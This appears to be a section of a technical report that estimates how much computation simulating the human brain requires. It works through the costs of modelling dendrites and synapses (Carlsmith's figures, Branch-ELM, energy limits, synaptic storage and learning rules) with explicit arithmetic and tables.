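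People's Daily Online's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) describes this as a comparison of rule and sensory information inside a single neuron. Xu went further and likened a dendrite to a supercomputer that does the work of several networked machines. The silencing experiment is good evidence that the dendrites contribute to the decision, and no simulation could provide that evidence. But the comparison need not be a large computation. If one input rose with the pitch of the sound and another with the position of the boundary, a point neuron could subtract the second from the first and fire when the result was positive. The recordings also don't show that the dendrite worked out the rule itself. Apical dendrites get many of their signals from higher areas of the brain, so other neurons may have inferred the rule and passed it on.

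## From one cell to the whole brain: how much computing dendrites add

The largest estimate of the brain's computing power based on dendrites comes from the seven-layer network that imitates a layer 5 pyramidal cell. Carlsmith multiplied the amount of arithmetic the network performs per second by the number of neurons in the brain and got about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is two million times the upper end of his simplest synapse-based estimate, and about twice Dettmers's earlier estimate, which used a different method. Most of that figure comes from the choice of network and from treating every neuron as a large pyramidal cell.

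### Where 2 × 10^21 comes from

The simulated cell has 639 compartments, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory input, so the network receives 1,278 input channels. Carlsmith assumes that each of the 128 units in the first layer looks at the last 35 milliseconds of every channel. Each unit then has 1,278 × 35 weights, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition (a multiply-add) per millisecond:

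1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-adds per millisecond

Each of the other six layers receives 128 channels from the layer below, again over 35 milliseconds:

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiply-adds per millisecond

The total is 9.2 million multiply-adds per millisecond, which Carlsmith rounds to 10 million. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, simulating one cell takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and simulating 10^11 cells takes 2 × 10^21. The 35 milliseconds is a simplification, because Beniaguev and colleagues gave the first layer a longer window than the rest, but Carlsmith reports that Beniaguev thought the estimate looked about right.

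Carlsmith gave the result little weight because it came from one study, then unpublished, that required very precise predictions. He also thought a more thorough search might find a smaller network. But he listed reasons the figure could be too low as well, such as a need for finer time steps or a more complex model of the cell.

### Which cells, and how many spikes

The corrections below are this report's own calculations from published numbers, not Carlsmith's, and the results could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

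Most of the brain's neurons are very different from layer 5 pyramidal cells. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells, which are tiny and have about four short dendrites and a handful of inputs. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes at most about 13 operations per millisecond, so modelling all the granule cells this way would take about 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is negligible beside 10^21 FLOP/s. Roughly three quarters of the cortex's 16 billion neurons are pyramidal. Applying the seven-layer network only to those 12 billion cells reduces the total to about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Modelling the cortex's inhibitory cells with the same network would add a third.

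The first layer also does a great deal of unnecessary work. Its input consists almost entirely of zeros, and multiplying a weight by zero achieves nothing. At its strongest, the input in the experiment amounted to 16,000 spikes per second, or 16 per millisecond spread over 1,278 channels. Over a window of 35 milliseconds, that makes 560 spikes among 44,730 entries. A program that skips the zeros only has to add up the weights for the spikes:

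16 × 35 × 128 ≈ 72,000 additions per millisecond

This replaces 11.5 million operations and cuts the first layer's computation by more than 99 percent. The other six layers still need 6.9 million operations per millisecond, so the requirement falls only to about 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell and about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the cortex. Ordinary chips are bad at skipping zeros, but Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem that some newer chips are designed to address. The neuron-count formula already leaves out silent synapses.

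### A smaller model of the same cell

The biggest correction comes from changing the type of network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the convolutional network was so large because it suited the task badly. They took the simulated inputs and outputs that Beniaguev and colleagues had released and trained a model with a memory on them. In every millisecond, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron does the following:

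1. Each synapse updates a trace of its recent spikes, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with 40 hidden units reads the traces, together with the contents of 20 memory units, and proposes a change to each memory unit.
3. Each memory unit decays a little and takes in its proposed change.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the probability of a spike, and another gives the voltage at the cell body.

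The third step can be written as

m(t) = κ m(t − 1) + λ(1 − κ) Δm(t), with κ = e^(−1 ms / τ)

where m is the content of a memory unit, Δm the proposed change and τ the unit's time constant, which the model learns. The constant λ, set to 10, lets the memory change quickly. The memory carries the cell's state forward, which the convolutional network had no means of doing.

The ELM neuron reached an AUC of about 0.992 with 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 0.991 for the convolutional network, which had about 10 million. Spieler and colleagues then built Branch-ELM, a version that adds up the traces of neighbouring synapses in 45 overlapping groups, like stretches of dendrite, and passes the sums to the small network. It matched the cell about as well with 8,104 parameters, and an even smaller version scored 0.9915 with 5,329.

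Simple addition within each group was enough, which suggests that inputs to the same short stretch of dendrite combine almost linearly in this cell, at least under random stimulation. Grouping non-neighbouring synapses made the predictions worse, so the model's accuracy depends partly on the shape of the dendritic tree.

The cell is still more complex than a point neuron. A leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron fitted to the same data had an AUC of 0.9117, so it scored about 88 silent milliseconds per second above a typical spike, compared with about 8 for the ELM neuron. This may slightly understate how accurate a point neuron can be, because Spieler and colleagues suspect that theirs never reached its firing threshold. But the ELM neuron's accuracy also fell sharply when they removed its hidden layer or gave it fewer than 10 to 20 memory units.

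The paper lists the sizes of all the parts, so Branch-ELM is easy to cost. The small network takes 45 group totals and 20 memory values, has 40 hidden units and produces 20 outputs:

(45 + 20) × 40 + 40 × 20 = 3,400 multiply-adds per millisecond

That is 6,800 operations, and updating the memory adds a few hundred. The traces can add almost no computation because they all fade at the same rate, so a program can keep one running total for each of the 45 groups and change it only when a spike arrives. The whole cell then takes about 7,300 operations per millisecond, or 7 × 10^6 FLOP/s. Updating all 4,500 synaptic traces separately at every step would raise this to about 2.5 × 10^7 FLOP/s.

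| Step | Origin | FLOP/s per cell | Cells | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network for every neuron | Carlsmith | 2 × 10^10 | 10^11 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Cortical pyramidal cells only | New arithmetic | 2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Skip the zeros in the first layer | New arithmetic | 7 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM, all synapses updated | New arithmetic from Spieler and colleagues' sizes | 2.5 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^17 |
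| Branch-ELM, silent synapses skipped | New arithmetic from Spieler and colleagues' sizes | 7 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^16 |

The estimate falls by a factor of about 20,000. Changing the network used to imitate the neuron accounts for a factor of a thousand, although nobody had learned anything new about the neuron. Such a large drop in three years suggests that the earlier estimate mostly measured the network, and 9 × 10^16 may still be too high for the same reason.

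The estimate may also be too low, because the last two rows assume that every pyramidal cell in the human cortex is as easy to imitate as one simulated rat cell. The convolutional networks of Aizenbud and colleagues made about twice as many errors on human cells as on rat cells, and nobody has shown how much larger a Branch-ELM would have to be to make up the difference.

### The limit set by a branching tree

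Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, with a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Dendrites form a tree, and signals merge on their way to the cell body, so a cell cannot have more subunits than inputs. The added computation is therefore limited, as long as no subunit's nonlinearity takes a lot of computation.

In Carlsmith's example, an addition costs 1 operation and a nonlinearity costs 10. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs

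1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations

With ten dendritic subunits, each taking 100 of the inputs, the cell needs

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations

The last two terms are for adding up the ten results and applying the cell body's nonlinearity. The ten subunits therefore add only 11 percent. In the most elaborate tree, every fork merges two signals and applies a nonlinearity to the result. A thousand inputs then need 999 forks at 11 operations each, for a total of 10,989 operations. This is Carlsmith's maximum of about 11 times. Ten operations is a high estimate for a nonlinearity. Paul Christiano estimates that the most common one in artificial networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero, takes less than one FLOP.

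The limit would not hold if every subunit could receive every input, as in an ordinary artificial network. Ten subunits with 1,000 inputs each would need 10,120 operations, and a hundred would need about 100,000. This helps explain why the seven-layer network needs so much computation, since each of its units receives input from all the channels of the layer below. Even Branch-ELM connects all 45 groups to all 40 hidden units, which no dendrite does. Spikes that travel back into the dendrites let distant branches influence one another somewhat, but Carlsmith expects the dendritic tree to restrict this communication too.

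He also points out that the argument has a gap, because its example assumes that both models process all their inputs at every step, whereas neuron-count estimates count an operation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. A cell with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets an average of one spike per millisecond and so needs one addition per millisecond. If it also has 100 subunits that each apply a nonlinearity every millisecond, that takes another 1,000 operations. The dendrites then multiply the computation by a thousand instead of 11.

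That comparison overstates the relative increase from dendrites, because a point neuron needs regular updates as well. If a leaky integrate-and-fire cell takes 13 operations per millisecond, the total rises from 14 to about 1,014, a factor of about 70. A program could also skip idle subunits. In a typical millisecond a spike reaches only one of the 100, and updating only that one makes the increase small again. But an NMDA spike long outlasts the inputs that caused it, and the program has to track the branch's voltage throughout. How much computing dendrites add therefore depends on how many branches are active at once, which recordings from living animals have not yet settled.

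Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the tree argument plausible, but Shaul Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford, was sceptical. He thought it was not enough to point out that small multi-layer models of dendrites need little compute. He also thought it was not obvious that the usual compartmental models capture everything a neuron does, and said that NMDA receptors make a cell's response more complex because they act slowly. Branch-ELM's success does not resolve his doubt about compartmental models, because Branch-ELM imitates one.

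### How much a simple model can predict

Direct tests suggest that simpler models, with only one or two nonlinearities, can predict a good deal of a neuron's behavior. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) tried to predict the voltage at the cell body of a simulated mouse layer 2/3 pyramidal cell. They adjusted the cell's input until its dendrites behaved like those recorded in living mice. The cell had more than 600 excitatory synapses in 13 groups. Synapses in the same group tended to be active together and lay close to one another on the dendritic tree. The random stimulation in the imitation experiments had no such clusters.

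The predictions came from models with 1 to 23 subunits in up to six layers. A model that summed all the inputs and then applied one S-shaped function for the entire dendritic tree was more than 90 percent accurate. Adding layers of subunits and sending each input through two parallel channels with different speeds and nonlinearities each improved the prediction somewhat. Kim and colleagues later found an arrangement much like these parallel channels in CA1 cells. Two other types of cell gave similar results to the first.

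Ujfalussy and colleagues also showed why slice experiments can be a poor guide to how much dendrites matter. When they stimulated up to 40 neighbouring synapses in quick succession, as in slice experiments, changing the strength of the NMDA receptors turned the cell's response from less than the sum of its inputs to much more. Under lifelike input, the same change had very little effect apart from a slight constant shift in voltage. Conversely, two cells that differed only in how their NMDA receptors weakened with repeated use looked identical in the slice-style test but responded very differently to lifelike input.

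However, predicting the voltage below the firing threshold is easier than predicting spikes, and a small error in voltage can change the timing of a spike or remove it. The 90 percent figure therefore does not mean that one nonlinearity would meet the standard that Beniaguev and colleagues set.

Li and colleagues' 2019 model, the point neuron with one added current, also supports using a simple neuron model. How much computing it saves depends on how one calculates the added current. If every pair of active synapses needs its own term, 500 active synapses require about 125,000 terms, many more than the 3,400 multiply-adds in Branch-ELM.

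Real cells are a harder test than simulated ones. In a 2014 experiment cited in Carlsmith's literature survey, Naud and colleagues injected fluctuating currents into both the cell body and the apical dendrite of layer 5 cells in slices. Their model had only two compartments, and its spikes coincided with the cell's at a rate of 50 percent, or 72 percent after they adjusted for the cell's varying responses to the same current. The best models of cells stimulated only at the cell body reached about 76 percent, so including the dendrite reduced accuracy only slightly. But injected current bypasses the synapses, including the NMDA receptors that make the layer 5 cell so hard to imitate.

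Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, recalled that Bartlett Mel, one of the creators of the two-layer model, had estimated that about five subunits per cell would be enough. If each subunit performs 11 operations per millisecond, five require 55,000 FLOP/s, a little over four times as much as the most computationally demanding integrate-and-fire neuron.

### The price of each kind of model

The next table compares the main ways of modelling a neuron. Carlsmith takes the computing requirements of the integrate-and-fire and Hodgkin–Huxley models from a 2004 paper by Eugene Izhikevich. The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the ion channels that produce a spike but treats the cell as a single compartment. The last column applies each model to 10^11 neurons, as Carlsmith does, so restricting a compute-intensive model to cortical pyramidal cells would reduce its total by a factor of eight.

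| Model | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 10^11 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, one addition per arriving spike | 10^2 to 10^4 | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Integrate-and-fire, 1 ms steps | 5 × 10^3 to 1.3 × 10^4 | 5 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15 |
| 25 dendritic subunits, 1 ms steps | 3 × 10^5 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 0.1 ms steps | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Branch-ELM | 7 × 10^6 to 2.5 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^18 |
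| ELM with 53,000 parameters | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Full compartmental model, by counting its equations | 10^10 | 10^21 |
| Full compartmental model, inferred from running time | 10^13 | 10^24 |

The figures in the rows for subunits, the ELM neurons and the compartmental model were calculated for this report. The 25 subunits correspond to the number of independent NMDA spikes found in simulations of a human cell.

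A model that requires more computation does not always describe dendrites better. The Hodgkin–Huxley model requires four times as much computation as 25 subunits but does not include dendrites. It uses that computation to reproduce the shape of each spike, which has little effect on other cells because a synapse responds mainly to whether and when a spike arrives.

The full compartmental model has two rows because the evidence about its cost conflicts. Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it imitated. If that reflected the amount of arithmetic, and "several" meant three, the simulation would need about 10^13 FLOP/s per cell and a brain of such cells about 10^24. But a rough count of its equations gives a much lower figure. Each of the 639 compartments has 12 types of ion channel. Suppose that each channel costs as much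 as an entire Hodgkin–Huxley update, which is 120 operations every 0.1 milliseconds:

639 × 12 × 120 × 10,000 ≈ 9 × 10^9 FLOP/s

Time steps of 0.025 milliseconds would multiply this by four. By this count, the convolutional network does about as much arithmetic as the simulation, so most of its speed must come from using the hardware better. Graphics chips handle the large, regular multiplications of a convolutional network very efficiently, but are much less efficient at solving small chains of equations.

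Comparing two models of the same cell, with the same input, gives the clearest idea of what dendrites add. An integrate-and-fire neuron receiving 16 spikes per millisecond needs about 29 operations, while Branch-ELM needs 7,300, or 250 times as many, and makes a tenth as many ranking errors. A model with 25 subunits needs only about ten times as many operations as the integrate-and-fire neuron, but nobody has shown that 25 subunits can match this cell's spikes to the millisecond. Whether to multiply by ten or 250 depends largely on whether the rest of the brain uses such precise timing. Carlsmith guesses that average firing rates are enough in many places, though not everywhere.

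### What the brain's energy supply rules out

Physics offers a different kind of check on the larger figures. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase no more than 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Some of its energy goes to upkeep instead of signalling, which lowers the limit somewhat.

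Anders Sandberg, who has written about the computing needed to simulate brains, gave a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016. Carlsmith traces the difference to Sandberg's value for the minimum energy, 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. Using the base-10 logarithm of 2 in the formula instead of the natural logarithm produces that value, so it may be a slip.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. Adding two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so the computer loses at least 8 bits unless it keeps a copy of an input. A perfectly efficient machine running on 20 watts at body temperature could therefore perform at most 9 × 10^20 such operations per second. The brain is far less efficient. It runs on ATP, and each molecule releases about 36 times the Landauer minimum, so 20 watts is enough for at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules per second. The brain therefore cannot be performing 2 × 10^21 ordinary arithmetic operations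 per second.

This does not refute Carlsmith's high figure, because that figure estimates the computing needed to simulate the brain, while Landauer's principle limits only what happens in the brain itself. The two would have to match only if the brain worked by performing FLOPs. Carlsmith compares inferring one from the other to estimating the bricks for a new bridge from the mortar in an old one, which works only if the old bridge is made of brick. When two currents meet in a dendrite, they add because charge accumulates there, and no bits need to be erased as they are in a digital adder. A computer needs at least one operation for the same sum. Similarly, by one estimate that Carlsmith cites, multiplying two 8-bit quantities takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit but only four to eight in an analog one, which represents the quantities as currents.

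There is also a mathematical reason why a physical process does not correspond to a fixed number of simulation steps. Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, proved that even the equations of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can be hard to solve on a digital computer. If P and NP, two basic classes of computational problem, are different, then for some input signals that are easy to compute, the time needed to calculate the response to n digits grows faster than any polynomial in n. The energy used by a physical circuit that follows these equations would not depend on how many digits of its voltage someone wanted to calculate.

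The theorem concerns specially constructed inputs and ever greater precision, so it does not imply that modeling a real neuron takes a lot of computation. A real neuron's voltage is so noisy that, by an estimate Carlsmith quotes, it carries only six or seven bits, or about two decimal digits.

Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain's abilities would take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, mainly because the brain uses energy so inefficiently. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing a bit, known as Landauer's limit. Several physicists told him that something so warm, noisy and dissipative is unlikely to do more than one FLOP of useful computing for each such amount of energy. This argument rests on how well evolution builds computers and doesn't depend on Landauer's limit.

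## What a synapse stores, how it changes, and what the cell's molecules add

The usual formula counts one addition each time a spike reaches a synapse. A real synapse often fails to transmit the spike, spreads its effect over many milliseconds, and changes with use. Because there are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, a few extra operations at each synapse can add more to the total than a much better model of the cell body.

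### From spike to current

A synapse stores its neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles. When a spike reaches the ending, calcium flows in and may cause a vesicle to empty into the gap, though often none does. The probability of release ranges from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others. A program can draw a random number for each spike and add the weight only if release succeeds. Christiano told Carlsmith that such sampling should take little compute. Most network models leave the randomness out. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, thought it an open question whether the brain varies the randomness in complicated ways. Carlsmith suspects that unreliable synapses mainly save resources, since the brain can make a synapse reliable by giving it more release sites.

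When release succeeds, the receiving cell's channels open and close gradually, so the current rises and then fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 estimate that Carlsmith cites, allowed 40 operations per spike to model this current. He treated it as the 20-millisecond response of a second-order filter, a pair of linked equations whose output rises and then falls. Carlsmith was unsure of the exact reasoning, but two operations per millisecond for 20 milliseconds would give 40. Sarpeshkar added 10 operations for learning. With 240 trillion synapses and five spikes per second, 50 operations per spike come to 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

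Sarpeshkar called this a lower bound, but the running totals that Branch-ELM uses to reduce computation would bring the work down to about one addition per spike. The reduction is smaller if neighbouring synapses have many different time courses.

Synapses also change from one spike to the next. Each spike leaves some calcium behind, which makes release more likely next time, but it may also use up vesicles. A standard model, which Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram developed in the late 1990s, tracks the release probability u and the fraction x of vesicles still available. At each spike, u is updated first:

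u → u + U(1 − u), amount released = u × x, x → x − u × x

The constant U is the release probability of a rested synapse. Between spikes, u decays to zero and x recovers to one, over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If three spikes arrive too quickly for any recovery, the amounts released are:

| Rested release probability | First spike | Second spike | Third spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
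| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The same rule therefore strengthens an unreliable synapse during a burst and weakens a reliable one. A program needs to update u and x only when a spike arrives. Each update takes about 30 operations, most of them for two exponential decays, counted at ten operations each.

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per spike for transmission. The top of the range covers Sarpeshkar's 40 operations and leaves room for short-term changes and other complications. At 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

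### How many bits a synapse holds

The precision of a synapse's strength determines how much memory a simulation needs. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus are on spines, tiny knobs on the dendrite, and a larger spine head usually means a stronger synapse. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have then experienced the same activity in the axon and the dendrite, so a perfectly precise learning process should make them the same size, and any difference between them measures the imprecision.

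Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for such pairs in electron microscope images of CA1 in three rats and based their estimate on 17 of them. The median coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.083, compared with 0.39 for spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites. They calculated that 17 random pairs would match as closely as the 17 real ones only once in 5,000 attempts.

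The volumes of the paired spine heads varied by a factor of 60. The researchers calculated how many sizes would fit into that range if an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time:

N = log 60 ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The factor 1.015 comes from the 69 percent threshold. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, they concluded that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the largest of the three data sets. They sorted all 288 spine heads by size into non-overlapping bins, each as wide as the typical difference within a pair, and filled 24 bins. This would amount to 4.59 bits if every size were equally common, but the frequencies they observed gave 4.1 bits. The new method is less sensitive to outliers than the 2015 method. Adding one very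 large spine from an older study raised the count from 24 to 25, whereas the 2015 method would have given 39.

The close agreement between 26 and 24 is partly luck. Samavat and colleagues used a coefficient of variation of 0.12, about √2 times the earlier value. The difference may come from dividing by N − 1 instead of N when calculating the standard deviation of a pair, which increases the result by exactly √2. With the larger value, the 2015 formula gives only 19 sizes, but the full set of spines varied by a factor of 163, which brings the number back to 24. The choice hardly matters in bits, since 19 sizes are 4.2 bits and 26 are 4.7. The small number of pairs is a bigger problem, and Samavat and colleagues give their 24 a standard error of 5.4.

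Synapses elsewhere may store much less. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* found that synapse size in the visual cortex of a mouse was well described as the sum of a two-valued part and a continuous part. When two synapses joined the same pair of cells, their two-valued parts usually matched but their continuous parts did not. If only the matching part reflects learning, each synapse stores about one bit. However, the two synapses could be on different dendrites, so learning might also have made their sizes diverge through local events. A synapse's storage capacity may also change. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* found that strong stimulation increased the number of distinguishable synaptic strengths in the rat hippocampus.

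A network may also be unable to use all the information visible under a microscope. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper bound on retrievable information, which an observer could reach by inspecting each synapse. A network, however, has to retrieve the information through spikes. A perceptron, for example, can store at most about two random patterns per weight, however precise the weights are.

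Nor can a single spike reveal a synapse's exact strength. If release has probability p, the number of spikes needed to average the randomness down to a coefficient of variation CV is

n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × CV²)

For p = 0.2 and CV = 0.083, Bartol and colleagues get 581 spikes, which would take almost ten minutes at one spike per second. They suggest that chemical reactions in the spine set its size by averaging its activity over minutes. The brain cannot rely on 4.7 bits from any one synapse during a fast decision, which supports Carlsmith's guess about 8-bit arithmetic.

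At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would store 59 to 590 terabytes. At one bit per synapse, they would store 12.5 to 125 terabytes. Both totals assume that the strengths of different synapses are independent. If they are correlated, the brain stores less, and *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) develops formulas for the information in pairs and larger groups of synapses. A simulation also has to record where each connection leads. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, several times as many as storing the connection's strength, although a program can use shorter addresses because most connections are local.

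Storing a five-bit weight at each synapse doesn't raise the estimate in FLOP/s, because adding the weight is still one addition, but it does make memory a separate requirement. Carlsmith calculates that storing the weights at one byte per synapse would take the on-chip memory of 3,000 to 30,000 of the graphics chips he uses for comparison, even though one such chip could perform 10^14 FLOP/s.

### Learning at every synapse

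A brain that could not learn would fail at many of the tasks a forecaster cares about. In the best-known kind of learning rule, the change in a synapse depends on the order of spikes on its two sides. If the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell, the synapse strengthens, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse weakens. With Δt as the time of the receiving cell's spike minus that of the sending cell's, the usual formula is

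Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

The constants A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ is typically about 20 milliseconds. Any spike on either side of a synapse can change its weight, so the rule always applies at every synapse.

Computing a weight change from spike timing need not take much work. Each neuron can keep one trace, a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then decays. Whenever either cell fires, the program multiplies the other cell's trace by a constant and adds the result to the weight. That takes two operations per synapse for each spike in either cell, or four for every spike the synapse receives if both cells fire equally often. Carlsmith gives three to five operations per update for rules of this kind.

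The total depends far more on how often the program updates the synapses than on which rule it uses. The table compares updating only when a spike occurs with updating every synapse once per millisecond. The last row is for a hypothetical synapse with ten internal variables, each needing five operations.

| Process at each synapse | Operations | FLOP/s, updating at spikes | FLOP/s, updating every millisecond |
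|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed weight | 1 | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Spike-timing rule | 4 | 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^18 |
| Ten internal variables | 50 | 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^18 to 5 × 10^19 |

The total in the last row is 50 times the total in the first, while updating every millisecond instead of at every spike multiplies the total by 1,000 to 10,000. The extra updates are unnecessary for the spike-timing rule, because the weight cannot change between spikes. They would matter if learning depended on something that varies continuously, such as the local voltage or calcium concentration, and if a program had no shortcut for calculating how these change between spikes.

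Experiments on the hippocampus show that activity seconds apart, not just milliseconds apart, can change the strength of a synapse. In 2017, Bittner and colleagues reported that a CA1 cell in a running mouse could become a place cell after a single long-lasting dendritic spike. The spike changed the strength of inputs that were active up to several seconds before or after it, a window about a hundred times as long as the usual millisecond one. This lets an animal link places that it passes through seconds apart, but it requires the synapse, or something near it, to keep a record of recent activity until the dendritic spike arrives.

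The longer window takes less computation to model, because a record that fades over seconds doesn't need millisecond updates. Ten updates per second with two operations each would add 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s if every synapse kept its own record. If all the synapses of an axon could share one record, the total added would be only about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

Growing and removing synapses takes even less computation. A study Carlsmith cites found that 3 to 5 percent of spines in adult mice disappeared over two weeks and a similar number formed. Replacing 5 percent of 10^15 synapses every two weeks means about 40 million replacements per second. Even if each replacement took a million operations, the total would be 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

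Carlsmith also compares the brain with artificial networks, in which backpropagation roughly doubles the computation per example because the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Several experts he interviewed favoured an estimate of this size. Second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error, would need much more computation, but he found nobody who argued that the brain uses them. His own allowance for learning is again 1 to 100 operations per spike, although he calls it one of his largest uncertainties. Konrad Kording argued for a higher figure because the brain may also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses.

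### Hidden states that protect old memories

Simple learning rules have a problem that might justify more complicated synapses. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, explain that when synapses have only a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones. Suppose that N synapses are each either weak or strong, and that storing a memory sets each synapse to a required strength with probability q. After t more memories, the trace of the original stands out from the noise by roughly

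signal-to-noise ratio = q√N × e^(−qt)

The memory is lost when this ratio falls to one, at t = ln(q√N) ÷ q. With ten billion synapses and q = 0.5, that takes only 22 further memories. Lowering q, so that synapses change less readily, extends the lifetime to at most √N ÷ e, or about 37,000 memories, when q = e ÷ √N. But every memory is then faint from the start, with an initial ratio of only 2.7.

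Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed a way round this in 2005. Their model synapse has only two strengths, but each strength has a series of hidden levels. Repeated events in the same direction push the synapse to deeper levels, where it is less likely to switch. Two synapses of the same strength can therefore respond differently to the next event. Memories start strong, because the shallow levels change easily, and then fade roughly as a power of time instead of exponentially.

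In 2016, Marcus Benna and Fusi went further, modeling the synapse as a chain of containers of liquid joined by tubes. The level in the first container is the synapse's strength, which learning raises or lowers. The liquid slowly evens out along the chain and can flow back, so the later containers restore old values after the first has changed. In the usual version, each container holds twice as much as the one before and each tube carries half as much, so each stage is four times slower than the last. A memory's signal-to-noise ratio falls roughly as √(N ÷ t), where N is the number of synapses and t is the memory's age. Its lifetime is therefore almost proportional to N, which Benna and Fusi contrast with earlier models where it grew only with √N. Doubling the number of synapses nearly doubles the number of memories, instead of raising it by 41 percent.

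For ten billion synapses, the difference between √N and N is a factor of 100,000, so a modest amount of machinery inside each synapse can greatly improve memory. But the calculation assumes that memories are random patterns and that an ideal observer reads them. A network that has to recall a pattern from a partial cue may do worse. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* reports that the settings that let a network retrieve the most patterns do not always store the most information per synapse. Barrett and van Rossum found that below a critical number of synapses per neuron, comparable to the number in real brains, synapses with only a few possible strengths store about as much as continuous, unbounded ones. The overwriting problem may therefore be less serious than the simple formula suggests.

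There is some evidence that such synapses help with real tasks. In 2018, Kaplanis and colleagues built Benna and Fusi's model into artificial agents, which became less likely to forget old skills while learning new ones. According to Carlsmith, the team gave each connection 30 extra variables, but the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

The variables become progressively slower, which also limits the computation they require. If a program updates each of ten variables a quarter as often as the one before, it makes on average 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... ≈ 1.33 updates per step instead of ten. At five operations per update, it needs about 7 operations per step rather than the 50 in the table.

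### Dendrites as carriers of error signals

Computers can run backpropagation efficiently, but it is hard for a brain. The change to each synapse has to depend on how that synapse contributed to an error that may arise several layers away. In an artificial network, the program sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. But biological synapses mostly transmit in one direction, and by the time an error arrived, the activity that caused it might be over. Neuromodulators can broadcast a reward signal, but it acts slowly and on many cells at once.

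In the review *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026), von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues propose that dendrites exist partly to solve this problem. A point neuron has only one voltage, but a neuron with a separate dendrite can represent a prediction and an outcome at the same time. In the simplest model they discuss, from Urbanczik and Senn (2014), one set of inputs drives the dendrite while a teaching signal pushes the cell body towards the right answer. The dendrite's synapses change according to

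ΔW ∝ [φ(u) − φ(v*)] × r

Here u is the voltage at the cell body, v* is the voltage the dendrite alone would produce there, φ converts a voltage into a firing rate, and r is the firing rate of the input. If the teaching signal makes the cell fire ten times per second and the dendrite's prediction is six, the difference is four, and every active input to the dendrite strengthens. When the prediction matches the actual rate, learning stops and the teaching signal is no longer needed. More complex models send errors through several layers and can approximate backpropagation.

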